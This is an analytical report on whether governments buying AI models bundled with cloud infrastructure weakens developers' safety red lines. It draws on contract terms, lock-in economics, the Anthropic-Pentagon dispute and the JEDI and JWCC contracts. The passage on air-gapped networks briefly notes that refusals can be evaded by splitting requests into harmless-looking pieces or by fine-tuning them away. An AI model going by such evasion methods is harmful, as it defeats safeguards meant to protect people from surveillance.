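# Government cloud contracts and AI developers' safety red lines: does bundling make usage restrictions harder to keep?

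## What are safety red lines, and how do governments buy AI together with cloud infrastructure?

A safety red line is a use of an AI model that the model's developer refuses to permit to any customer, including a government that says the use is lawful. The two best-known examples are mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Governments often buy models together with cloud computing, data centres or another company's software. Bundling means supplying them together, in one contract or through one supplier, and it may affect whether a developer can keep its red lines once a government has the model. Red lines became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, styled the Department of War since September 2025) broke with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because Anthropic would not give up those two red lines.

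### Usage policies and red lines

Most leading AI developers publish a usage policy that says what customers may not do with the product. Cloud providers have them too. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) identifies 127 distinct prohibitions in the policies of 30 AI developers. Disinformation and harassment appear in 26 of the 30 policies, while weapons and surveillance appear in only seven each. These counts date from April 2024, and developers sometimes revise their policies. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI reportedly deleted a line against "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with armed forces easier.

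A published usage policy binds nobody until a contract incorporates it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the policy part of the agreement by requiring customers and their users to comply with it. Customers must also answer reasonable questions about their use, and Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking the policy. In the federal edition of the terms, for US agencies that order through the reseller Carahsoft, each order includes the usage policy as it stood on the start date. Apart from changes in the law, later updates bind the agency during that order only if it buys more services.

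Contract terms make certain uses a breach of contract, while safeguards are technical limits, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring, that make a use difficult. A model may still carry out a request that its developer forbids, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that a blocked output does not by itself mean that anyone broke the rules.

Anthropic's published policy is also far stricter than its red lines. It forbids using Claude for targeting, fire control or battlefield management, or for tracking people without their consent. But the policy allows separate government contracts that fit the restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers, provided Anthropic judges the remaining limits adequate. Actual military use can differ greatly from the published rules. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites press reports that Claude, running inside another company's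 software, was proposing targets for the US campaign in Iran while Anthropic was fighting for its two red lines. So the developer will relax an ordinary restriction for a suitable customer, but not a red line.

In February, Anthropic's chief executive explained both red lines in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. US agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a picture of any person's life, for a whole population at once. He argued that if this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. He did not object to lawful foreign intelligence. He opposed fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human in the loop, mainly because today's models are too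 unreliable, and he accepted that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. The weapons line could therefore move as models improve, while the concern about surveillance would grow. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists much the same two red lines and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit".

A red line makes more difference where the law permits a use than where a statute already forbids it. It therefore conflicts with "any lawful use", a contract term that lets a government use a product for any legal purpose, regardless of the vendor's usage policy.

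### The supply chain, from data centre to user

Several companies can stand between a developer and the official who types a request. From the ground up, the chain runs as follows.

1. Data centre and chips. The developer need not own them. At a site under construction in New Mexico, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.
2. Cloud platform. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computing power and storage, under usage policies of their own.
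3. Model catalogue. Inside the cloud platform, the customer picks from models by several developers. In 2024 Klyman named seven on Amazon's platform, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60 per cent of the 127 prohibitions. A cloud firm that wanted to enforce them all would have to run several different rulebooks at once, and Klyman found little evidence that any firm did.
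4. Model. The developer trains it and, in doing so, decides what it should refuse.
5. Integrator's application. An integrator is a company that builds a developer's model into its own product and holds the contract with the government. Palantir is the leading example, with its Maven Smart System for the US military.
6. Government user. This may be an analyst working in Maven on a classified network, or one of the 3 million military and civilian staff with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI portal, whose expansion Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*. The portal offered Google's Gemini first; OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived on 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

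Not every purchase passes through all six steps, and even within the Pentagon, suppliers and deployment methods vary from one network to the next. But each step may have its own contract, in which case a developer's rule reaches the final user only if every contract in between passes it on, which lawyers call flow-down. The duty can weaken along the way. For example, Anthropic's (2024) terms for selling Claude through Google's cloud required the customer to follow the usage policy, but to make only "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its own users complied.

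### Three kinds of bundling

In the simplest kind of bundle, one firm sells both the cloud and the model, as Google and Microsoft can. That firm writes the usage policy, runs the servers and signs the contract. One example is Google's Pentagon contract of July 2025, worth up to $200 million, which Google announced as a way to accelerate "AI and cloud capabilities." *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on this contract among other documents.

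A developer can instead sell its model through another firm's cloud or application, in which case it may have no contract with the government for that use. In September 2026, military users were working with ChatGPT and Grok inside Palantir's Maven, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

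The remaining kind is the sovereign AI deal, in which a state gets AI models together with data centres or cloud regions under some degree of national control. The largest example is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, a one-gigawatt AI cluster that shares its name with OpenAI's American data centres (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The Emirati company G42 leads the consortium building a five-gigawatt campus there, with US partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirates are revising the plan after the Iran war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI's ties to the emirate have also grown beyond computing. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports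 new agreements on public-sector use and talks about possible investment in OpenAI by funds from the region.

### What a red line needs in order to hold

Many restrictions depend on users' willingness to follow them. Most users don't want to do what a policy forbids, as Klyman points out, and companies tend to comply out of legal caution. A red line is harder to keep when a powerful customer wants to cross it. The developer then needs binding contract text, and it must be able to see how the customer uses the model, stop a use, and withstand the consequences of refusing.

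A hypothetical breach shows why it needs all four. A national police agency buys investigation software from an integrator, and the software runs a developer's model on a third company's cloud. One of the agency's units then buys commercial location and browsing records on several million residents and has the model profile everyone who attended certain demonstrations. The government's lawyers consider this lawful, but the developer considers it mass domestic surveillance.

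Suppose that only the contract text is missing. The developer can see the queries, can cut the service and would lose little by doing so. The integrator accepted the developer's usage policy, but its own contract with the agency omits those rules and permits any lawful use, so the agency has broken no promise. The developer has a legal dispute only with the integrator, which did none of the profiling, and the developer may itself be in breach if it cuts the service.

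Suppose the agency's contract clearly bans this use, but the software runs on an air-gapped network, one cut off from the internet and from the supplier. The ban binds the agency, but nobody at the developer learns that the unit ignored it. In other cases the developer sees only part of what customers do. Under the 2024 terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic received figures such as the volume of a customer's usage, but not the content, and volume alone would not show whether a customer was profiling protesters or translating manuals. A model's trained refusals still work on an isolated network and might block the crudest requests. They are a weak substitute for monitoring, because the unit can ask for its profiles in harmless-looking pieces, and Klyman cites research in which users removed a model's refusals by training it further.

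A developer that clearly bans a use and can see every query may still be unable to stop it. A no-suspension clause, of the sort at issue in Israel's Nimbus cloud contract with Google and Amazon, forbids the supplier to cut off or limit service even when the customer breaches the supplier's usage policy. Milder terms can have a similar effect for months. Anthropic's federal terms allow it to suspend or terminate service for a breach, as far as the law permits, but they also commit it to keep performing during a dispute and to comply with any decision of the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency. It is not obvious how those two provisions fit together. Tillipman argues more broadly that a contractor's remedy is usually money, received long after the contested use, and that even a firm right to terminate does not undo what the customer has already done. The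 police agency, for example, would still have the profiles it made before losing access.

An agency can threaten to buy elsewhere and advise every other ministry to do the same, and the developer may then let a violation pass even though its contract bans the use and it has the logs. How likely this is depends on the size of the loss and how many rivals are ready to sell. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so a developer can survive a refusal on that scale. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, the department did more than take its business elsewhere. It declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, which lets the department exclude it. In May the Pentagon signed seven other companies for its classified networks, as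 Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Where bundling might come in

For a government buyer, a vendor's ability to stop a use is a risk to plan for. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats a vendor's policies, its updates and its power to withdraw service as risks to a sovereign military, because each can change what commanders are able to do. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic.

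Bundling could make the four conditions easier or harder to meet. Extra companies in the chain may drop a restriction or hide the use from the developer, and a bigger package gives the seller more to lose. But a model that runs only in the cloud can be easier to monitor than a copy on the customer's own machines. OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment under its Pentagon agreement lets it run classifiers (automated checks for forbidden uses) and keeps its models off the devices in the field that an autonomous weapon would need.

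How the AI is packaged may also make no difference. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services. According to Tillipman, Anthropic then had a direct agreement with the department and also supplied Claude through Palantir, and the instruction put both arrangements in conflict with Pentagon policy.

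## How could bundling weaken a restriction, and who is locked in to whom?

Bundling most directly affects a developer's ability to refuse a use because it can increase the business the developer risks losing. A company that sells a government only a model risks one contract when it enforces a red line, while a company that also rents the government its servers and storage may risk those contracts too. But a government whose records and software are on a company's servers can't easily leave. Lock-in, a position in which leaving costs so much that the threat to leave is weak, can therefore bind the supplier, the government, or both.

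Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s. They focused mostly on prices, but a seller can drop a usage restriction as a concession to a buyer, much as it can offer a discount.

### Switching costs, hold-up and tying

A switching cost is the money, time and disruption involved in changing supplier. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the research, describes how such costs tie customers to early choices and give the seller market power over them later. Sellers anticipate this and compete for that later power with introductory offers and low opening prices. So a buyer's bargaining position is strongest before it signs, while several sellers still want its business, and weakest once its data, staff and procedures depend on one of them. A government that wants a restriction removed should therefore ask before signing.

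Hold-up can happen when one party has made an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other party uses this to renegotiate the terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printer whose press serves one publisher for $5,500 a day. The next-best customer would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can push the price down by almost $2,000 a day, because the printer still has no better offer. The economist Oliver Williamson called the underlying change the "fundamental transformation", in which a buyer and a seller who each had many possible partners before signing have few or no alternatives afterwards.

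Both sides of a government AI contract make investments of this sort. A supplier that builds a data centre to one government's security rules may find few other customers for it, so the government can press the supplier for concessions. An agency that retrains its staff and rebuilds its procedures around the supplier's software is exposed to the same pressure from the supplier. Klein and his co-authors discuss two remedies, long-term contracts and common ownership. Governments can use a version of either, by writing continuity of service into the contract or by running the system themselves.

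Tying means selling one product only together with another. Whinston (1990) showed in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* that a monopolist can profitably use a tie to extend its power into a second market if rivals there need a certain volume of sales to survive and the monopolist can commit itself to the tie. Critics of an older version of this theory had argued that a monopolist had no reason to do this, since it could already take its full profit on the product it controlled. A firm that commits to a tie competes harder for every customer, because losing a sale of the second product also means losing the profit on the first. In Whinston's model the firm competes by cutting its price, but a cloud company anxious to keep a government customer might drop a restriction instead.

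Tying a model to a cloud contract could also make a red line ineffective without any developer relaxing its rules. If a government takes the cloud company's own model along with the servers, an independent developer with stricter rules never gets the contract. It is less clear how often cloud companies would want to exclude other developers. Whinston found that a monopolist has less motive to exclude rivals when the second product is useless without the monopolized one, because it can profit from rivals' good products by charging more for its own. Cloud companies earn money by hosting other developers' models, which may be why they offer catalogues of them.

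### The supplier's decision

A simple inequality puts these ideas together. A developer that also supplies infrastructure will enforce its red line if

B > m + qM + P

- B is what holding the line is worth to the developer, including its reputation, the goodwill of its staff and its own convictions.
- m is the profit on the model contract, which the developer loses by enforcing.
- M is the profit on the bundled infrastructure.
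- q is the chance that enforcing costs the developer the infrastructure business too.
- P is any penalty for enforcing, such as damages for breach of contract or an official blacklisting.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that B is 100 and m is 40, and that the developer sells no infrastructure and faces no penalty. Enforcing the restriction costs it 40 and is worth 100, so it enforces. Now suppose it also sells infrastructure worth 300 in profit, and enforcing carries a 30 per cent chance of losing that business. The expected loss of 90 raises the total cost of enforcing to 130, so the developer does not enforce, even though its convictions have not changed.

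With these figures, the developer stops enforcing once q passes 20 per cent. If the infrastructure were worth 3,000 in profit, it would stop once q passed 2 per cent. A supplier may see a risk of that size even if the government never openly threatens anything. The government also need not cancel existing work, because it can award the next contract to someone else. M is therefore best read as the profit the supplier expects from the whole future relationship. But if cloud purchasing and AI policy sit in separate offices that never discuss each other's contracts, q may be close to zero, and the bundle then makes no difference to the decision, however large M is.

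A large enough penalty P can end enforcement even without bundling. In the first example, a penalty above 60 would have done so. The penalty may come from the contract, for example through a no-suspension clause. Governments can also impose penalties that ordinary customers cannot, such as the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

When a developer sells through another company's cloud, the infrastructure profit M belongs to that company, and the developer's own sum is still m plus P. But the cloud company now has a lot to lose over a restriction it did not write and may not care about. It can press the developer to relax the restriction, leave it out of its own contract with the government, or steer the customer to a more permissive model in its catalogue. Outsiders would find this pressure hard to detect, since it could all happen between two companies under a confidential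 agreement.

The inequality treats every dollar alike, but a large cloud company can absorb the loss of a model contract that might threaten a start-up's survival, and companies that sell bundles tend to be large. They also have more private and foreign customers who might object if the company dropped its rules for one government, which could make B larger for them. Both effects weaken the bundling argument, but the formula doesn't show by how much.

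### The government's decision

The government will tolerate a restriction if the forbidden use is worth less to it than the cost of replacing the supplier. If the use is worth 80, for example, the government will switch suppliers if replacement costs 30 but accept the restriction if it costs 200.

Bundling can raise that replacement cost. If the supplier knows the government will stay, it expects to keep both the model contract and the infrastructure business. In the worked example, its cost of enforcing the restriction then falls from 130 to whatever penalty it faces, which may be zero. The same infrastructure business can therefore make a red line too expensive to keep or almost free, depending on whether the government can afford to leave.

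Customer lock-in helps the developer only if the developer remains both entitled and willing to stop service. Under a no-suspension clause, a government with a replacement cost of 200 never has to pay it. It keeps the supplier, goes ahead with the forbidden use and gains the full 80 that the use is worth to it. The result is the same if the contract allows suspension but everyone knows the supplier would never suspend service. The table shows the combinations for the same forbidden use.

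| Cost of replacing the supplier | Can and will the supplier stop service? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | The government leaves, and may get the forbidden use from another supplier |
| 200 | Yes | The government stays and accepts the limit |
| 30 or 200 | No | The government stays and crosses the line |

In the first row, the developer has kept its red line in the sense that its own model is no longer used for the forbidden purpose, but it hasn't prevented other models from being used for it.

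Some layers of the supply chain are also harder to replace than others. A ministry might need years to leave a cloud platform but only weeks to swap one model for another inside it. The ministry is then locked in to the cloud company, while the developer whose restriction is in dispute is easy to replace. A company that owns both the platform and the model could in principle threaten to withdraw the cloud service to protect a restriction on the model, but this would be drastic, and officials might well not believe the threat.

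The cost of replacing a developer can also fall over time. A government that resents a restriction can tolerate it for a year while it prepares an alternative, so lock-in may protect the developer only temporarily. An agency that expects to become dependent has good reason to demand "any lawful use" terms and a no-suspension clause at the outset, which can remove the leverage that lock-in would have given the developer.

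### How far are governments locked in?

*Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), provides the broadest evidence on cloud computing. It found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers change cloud provider in a given year. Customers face fees for moving their data out, software built for one provider's services must be adapted to run on another's, and staff skills don't transfer easily. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services each held 30 to 40 per cent of the combined UK and European Economic Area market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, and both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. In the inequality, M is large and replacement is expensive.

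The CMA also found a case that resembles tying. Customers who run Microsoft software on a rival's cloud often pay more or get a worse product than on Microsoft's own, and the CMA concluded that this weakens Amazon and Google as competitors. Many customers also promise to spend a set amount with one provider in return for a discount, but the CMA judged these agreements harmless in their current form because rivals could still compete against them profitably.

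These findings concern prices and choice, and cover businesses and public bodies together. The low switching rate could partly reflect satisfied customers, although the CMA did identify real barriers. It also found that AI so far plays only a limited part in customers' choice of cloud provider. If customers choose models and cloud providers largely separately, a dispute over a model might not affect the cloud contract, and q would be low. This inference is weak because a government angry about a refusal isn't choosing a cloud provider on its features.

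UK spending on cloud services had risen by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020. At that rate, annual spending more than doubles in three years, so customers have yet to commit over half of what they will be spending by then. An existing customer may be firmly locked in for the systems it has already moved, but the supplier still has to win much of its future business, so each would have some leverage over the other.

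For governments, the most detailed account is an investigation by the newsroom ProPublica into an offer that Microsoft made to US agencies in 2021. After a series of foreign cyberattacks, President Biden asked technology companies to help strengthen federal defences, and Microsoft offered free security upgrades for up to a year, with free consultants to install them. The upgrades belonged to a licence that cost nearly 60 per cent more than the one many agencies had, and Microsoft's salespeople had been trying to sell it to them for years with little success. Former employees said the company expected agencies to find it too costly and cumbersome to leave once the trial ended. According to former salespeople, all the Pentagon customers that took the offer, including every military service, later began paying. Microsoft also hoped the upgrades would increase use of Azure, its cloud platform,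 and its staff advised agencies to drop competing security products as redundant.

An earlier Microsoft giveaway, a free year of an auditing tool, had worked much less well, and the company was surprised how few agencies took it up. Karan Sondhi, a former salesman, explained that people won't necessarily use a free product if installing it and retraining staff is a nuisance, so in the later offer the consultants did that work. If Sondhi is right, the installation did more than the price to keep the agencies as customers. The same may be true of AI, since a chatbot that officials open in a browser is much easier to abandon than a model connected to case files and approval systems.

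Microsoft disputes this account of its motives, saying its only goal was to meet an urgent government request and that agencies were free to use other vendors. The Pentagon said it had tested several vendors' products, and its chief information officer at the time said officials chose Microsoft's because they knew it worked. Many of ProPublica's sources were anonymous, and Sondhi now works for a competitor. Even if their account is right, it shows a supplier using lock-in to sell more. Microsoft was not trying to stop the government from doing anything, and a company with that much revenue to protect might be especially reluctant to try.

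Bright, Emeny and colleagues (2026) report in *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* that the US Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft's office software than Google's would have cost, because switching would have cost even more. They cite the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog. They expect military AI to be harder to replace than ordinary software because secrecy limits the testing of alternatives, few companies have staff with the right clearances, and users grow used to a particular model's quirks. But they also argue that open standards and software layers that work with several vendors can keep a system portable, and they cite Pentagon experiments that used this approach.

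The closest parallel to Microsoft's offer in AI is OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, negotiates prices for all agencies at once. In August 2025 GSA announced that every agency in the three branches of government could have Claude for $1 for up to a year, with technical help to build it into their work (GSA, 2025). ChatGPT cost the same, Google's Gemini 47 cents and Grok 42 cents. ProPublica has compared these prices with Microsoft's free upgrades and warned agencies to consider what they would pay later.

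Some of the cheap offers have now ended. In *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, Will (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced its $1 offer with half-price usage charges until the end of 2028. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) describes a similar change, to a 40 per cent discount, after a year in which use of Claude at federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold. Neither deal requires a minimum purchase. Other cheap offers were still available in late November, when GSA's price list, *Buy SI*, showed Gemini at 47 cents and Grok at 42 cents per agency until early 2027.

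This is the pricing pattern that Farrell and Klemperer describe, but the pattern alone doesn't prove lock-in. An agency that can try four rival models for less than $3 in total is well placed to avoid depending on any of them. At $1 per agency, m was close to zero or below it, so a developer that enforced its policy against one agency gave up almost no current income and risked only future sales. Usage charges raise m as the agency relies on the model more, so over time it should become more expensive both for the developer to refuse and for the agency to leave.

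The Department of Health and Human Services shows signs of depending on Anthropic, yet it has also begun moving one of its services to another vendor. In October 2026, with the $1 deal about to expire, the department announced that it would award Anthropic an interim contract without competition, saying that only Claude could continue its existing Claude service. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, saw this as an apparent admission of dependence and doubted that the reason could justify skipping a competition for what looked like fairly general chatbot services. But earlier in the year, after the Trump administration had banned Anthropic's products across the government, the Food and Drug Administration, part of the department, began moving its Claude-based chatbot Elsa to Gemini.

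One part of the department started to switch under political pressure, but the department as a whole later chose to avoid the trouble of switching. It is hard to tell from this how burdensome switching would have been. The episode does suggest that calculations of the burden of replacing a supplier should not treat the government as a single unit. The officials who announced the ban did not have to rebuild the health department's software, and the department's dependence on Claude evidently did not stop them.

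Smaller governments may be in an even weaker position. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, who said they had little leverage over AI vendors. The study also found that staff could acquire free or cheap tools without the checks that normally apply to city purchases. When nobody negotiates a purchase, the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, presumably apply. If a city acquires a cheap bundle this way, the restrictions could remain in place on paper without anyone at the city having read them.

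### What the cases should show

This evidence makes it plausible that governments become dependent on their suppliers, most clearly in cloud computing and office software. But it includes no case of a supplier dropping a safety restriction to protect infrastructure revenue. The history of particular contracts is a better guide to whether that happens, and the bargaining argument leads to several predictions about that history.

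If infrastructure revenue leads suppliers to relax their restrictions, companies with large cloud businesses should allow more uses than companies that sell only models to the same government. That comparison can mislead, because B differs between companies and nobody outside can observe it. A cloud company may care less about a given red line and would have sold its model without restrictions anyway. It would be stronger evidence if one company's rules loosened as its infrastructure business with a government grew, or if its bundled contracts were more permissive than its separate ones.

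There should also be signs that the two kinds of business are connected, such as officials bringing up other contracts while arguing about usage terms, or a supplier losing cloud work after refusing a use. Concessions should come mainly before signing or at renewal, when the government can still choose another supplier. A supplier that gives in mid-contract, to a customer with no ready alternative, is probably responding to something other than the threat of lost business.

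If bundling hardly matters, a government that demands the same terms from every supplier and has several willing to sell should get those terms with or without a bundle. It should also be able to punish a developer that has no infrastructure business to lose. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic fits this prediction better than it fits the argument that bundling weakens restrictions.

The opposite prediction is that bundling strengthens suppliers. A company that a government cannot quickly replace should be able to refuse a use and keep its other business. It can also respond more mildly than a developer with a single product, by switching off one service and leaving the rest running. If this is right, there should be cases where a large infrastructure supplier stopped a government from doing something and kept most of the contract.

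## Did the Pentagon's cloud contracts, JEDI and JWCC, change what suppliers were willing to forbid?

Google once publicly promised to keep its AI out of weapons, but dropped the promise as its cloud business with the Pentagon grew. It stayed out of the JEDI cloud contract in 2018, joined the replacement, JWCC, in 2022, withdrew the promise in February 2025 and signed an agreement for classified AI work in 2026. This is roughly the sequence we would expect if infrastructure revenue makes suppliers relax their restrictions. But Google's rivals, its management and American politics also changed during those years, so the sequence doesn't prove that the revenue caused Google to relax its restrictions.

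### JEDI and Google's withdrawal

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract (JEDI) was a plan to buy cloud computing for the whole Pentagon from one company. The Pentagon opened the competition in July 2018 and offered the winner up to $10 billion over ten years. This was an extreme form of bundling, since the winner would provide storage, computing power and machine-learning tools for everything from payroll to combat.

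Google was then in a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter against the work, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In June 2018 it published its AI Principles, which listed applications for which it would not design or deploy AI, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google added that it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

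On 8 October 2018 Google announced that it would not bid for JEDI, saying that it had no assurance the work would fit its AI Principles and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract. It also criticised the choice of a single supplier and said it would have bid for some of the work if the Pentagon had divided it up.

Google gave up a chance at $10 billion to keep a restriction, but that chance was probably small because it lacked the necessary certifications. Amazon was the favourite and had held a large cloud contract with the CIA since 2013. If Google's chance of winning was 5 per cent, for instance, its expected loss was a twentieth of the contract's profit. Google's two reasons for not bidding, its principles and its missing certifications, are also hard to separate, since a company that expects to lose has little to gain from bidding and something to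 gain from citing its principles.

The bundle may even have made Google stricter in practice. With separate contracts, it could have supplied storage and office software and declined anything close to targeting. Under JEDI, it had to accept all of the work or none, and it declined.

Microsoft and Amazon stayed in the competition. Some Microsoft employees called on the company to withdraw, but its president, Brad Smith, replied that it would keep supplying the armed forces and try to influence the rules on military AI as a supplier. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

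Microsoft won the JEDI contract on 25 October 2019. Amazon sued the following month, alleging that President Trump's hostility towards Jeff Bezos had influenced the decision, and in February 2020 a judge halted the work. The Pentagon confirmed its choice of Microsoft that September but cancelled the contract on 6 July 2021, saying its needs had changed. The lawsuit concerned the fairness of the award, not usage restrictions. Because the main work never got going, JEDI can't show how much pressure a sole supplier would have faced to drop its rules.

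### What JWCC requires of its suppliers

The Pentagon cancelled JEDI and announced its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), on the same day. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle each hold a JWCC contract and compete for individual orders, up to a shared ceiling of $9 billion. *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022) reported the awards in December 2022. The Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, stressed that the department could now deal with the four companies directly rather than through a reseller. That removes one point at which a supplier's restriction could fail to reach the user.

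The new structure also resolved Google's complaint about the single award. In November 2021 Thomas Kurian, head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the company could do much of the work without breaching its AI Principles. With four suppliers, Google could in principle compete for the orders it was comfortable with and leave the others to its rivals.

JWCC's work statement, which the Pentagon has released alongside the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Quality Assurance Surveillance Plan* (2021), requires suppliers to provide AI and machine-learning tools at every classification level. Military users must be able to label data, train models and apply the results on missions, and portable devices must keep running these tools when the network is down. The text predates ChatGPT, so its drafters probably had image recognition and forecasting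 in mind. But they defined AI broadly, as a system that can solve complex problems or take appropriate actions to achieve its goals, and a modern language model easily fits that definition.

The requirement that matters most for red lines is "commercial parity", which means the Pentagon's catalogue is supposed to contain everything the supplier sells to the public, now and in the future. When a supplier launches a new commercial service, it has 30 days to submit it for security authorisation at all classification levels, or to start the approvals needed to get that authorisation. The contracting officer must approve any exceptions.

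Suppose a cloud company releases a powerful new model and wants to keep it off secret networks until it better understands how soldiers would use it. The company would have to ask the Pentagon for an exception, because it has already promised to offer its whole commercial range, whereas an independent developer could decline to sell. The parity rule exempts products that other firms own, operate and sell through the supplier's marketplace, so it most constrains a company that makes both the cloud and the model. The contract's terms alone therefore make restrictions harder to keep when the cloud and the model are bundled, even if the Pentagon never threatens to cancel anything.

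The duty obliges the supplier to put a service forward for authorisation, but not to agree to every use of it afterwards. Parity could even protect some safeguards, because the classified version of a service must behave like the commercial one unless government security restrictions prevent it. A model that refuses certain requests in its public version could presumably refuse them on a secret network too. But parity is only the minimum, and nothing in the work statement stops the Pentagon from asking for a more permissive version.

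#### Commercial terms and conflicts between documents

The work statement contains no acceptable-use clause, so it neither incorporates a supplier's usage policy nor overrides one by name. It also has no rule on which document prevails in a conflict. These gaps are only weak evidence about the whole contract, because special terms like these normally go in a contract's Section H, which the work statement cites for other requirements.

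Under JWCC, all licensing of other companies' software must comply with the contract's terms, whatever the developer and the cloud supplier have agreed. Where the government brings its own licence, or the cloud supplier adds no charge for the product, the supplier may not impose extra licence conditions. The government negotiates any such conditions directly with the software's owner, unless it already has terms in place. A developer selling this way could therefore insist on its own red line, but could not rely on the cloud supplier to add one.

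The same document sets a goal for these products beyond the minimum acceptable standard. The cloud supplier would take responsibility for everything in its catalogue, all of it would come under JWCC's terms, and "no other Term or Condition applies". A developer's usage policy would then not apply unless it was already part of the JWCC contract. The passage shows that officials wanted one uniform set of terms in 2021, well before the dispute with Anthropic. Because it describes only a goal, it isn't evidence that the Pentagon has set aside any developer's policy.

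For contract changes and termination, the work statement refers to the government's standard clause for commercial purchases, FAR 52.212-4. At the time, that clause ranked a software licence attached to the contract as an addendum above exhibits such as a work statement. But it ranked the supplier's duty to keep performing during a dispute above the licence. If JWCC kept this standard order, a supplier could have to keep providing the service until a dispute over its licence restrictions was resolved, even if it eventually won.

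#### Seeing and stopping a use

JWCC's work statement has no clause forbidding suppliers to suspend service. The only suspension it describes is under an optional spending cap, which pauses further purchases when an office reaches its budget so that the office doesn't break the law on unauthorised spending. However, suppliers must staff their services for uninterrupted performance at all hours, every day of the year. A company that cut off a military user for breaching its usage policy would need a right to do so from elsewhere in the contract, and the Pentagon could cite the staffing requirement against it.

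Suppliers keep the physical means of stopping a service. The Defense Information Systems Agency requires each company to keep full control of its JWCC infrastructure, including unrestricted physical access, so that it can carry out the government's instructions within eight hours. A company that loses control risks termination. The government can also turn any cloud service on or off itself, for all users or for a chosen group. Disconnected portable devices are exempt from the control requirement, and the supplier may have no practical way to intervene in their use.

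A supplier would also struggle to learn about a forbidden use. Its monthly reports cover quantities such as network traffic, processor cores and storage, which reveal little about what the Pentagon uses them for. The Pentagon can also keep sole control of the keys that encrypt its stored data. Suppliers produce detailed activity logs for security, and their cleared staff might notice something, but neither the suppliers nor their staff may disclose non-public information about the Pentagon's files or data processing without authorisation. An Amazon engineer who discovered that an agency was using another developer's model for mass surveillance would therefore need authorisation to tell that developer.

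#### Leaving a supplier

JWCC makes the government somewhat less dependent on any one supplier. If an order calls for it, the company must explain step by step how to move data, settings and source code to another cloud. Suppliers must also sell separately anything they offer in a bundle, which stops a company from tying its AI model to its servers.

Even with instructions for moving, an agency that wanted to leave would have to arrange and pay for the migration separately, because the work statement excludes migration services from the contract. Easier switching has mixed effects on red lines. It gives an agency a way around a supplier's refusal, but it also gives the agency less reason to demand a no-suspension clause, since losing one supplier would do less harm.

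### The follow-on contract

If the Pentagon uses both option years, JWCC will run until 27 November 2027. In May 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency published a draft work statement for the next contract, the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing* describes a market with three tiers: the largest cloud companies, a wider range of online software and infrastructure services, and small businesses and other commercial innovators. The draft covers only the first tier. The agency expected to publish the final request for proposals by the end of 2026 and to start awarding contracts in 2027.

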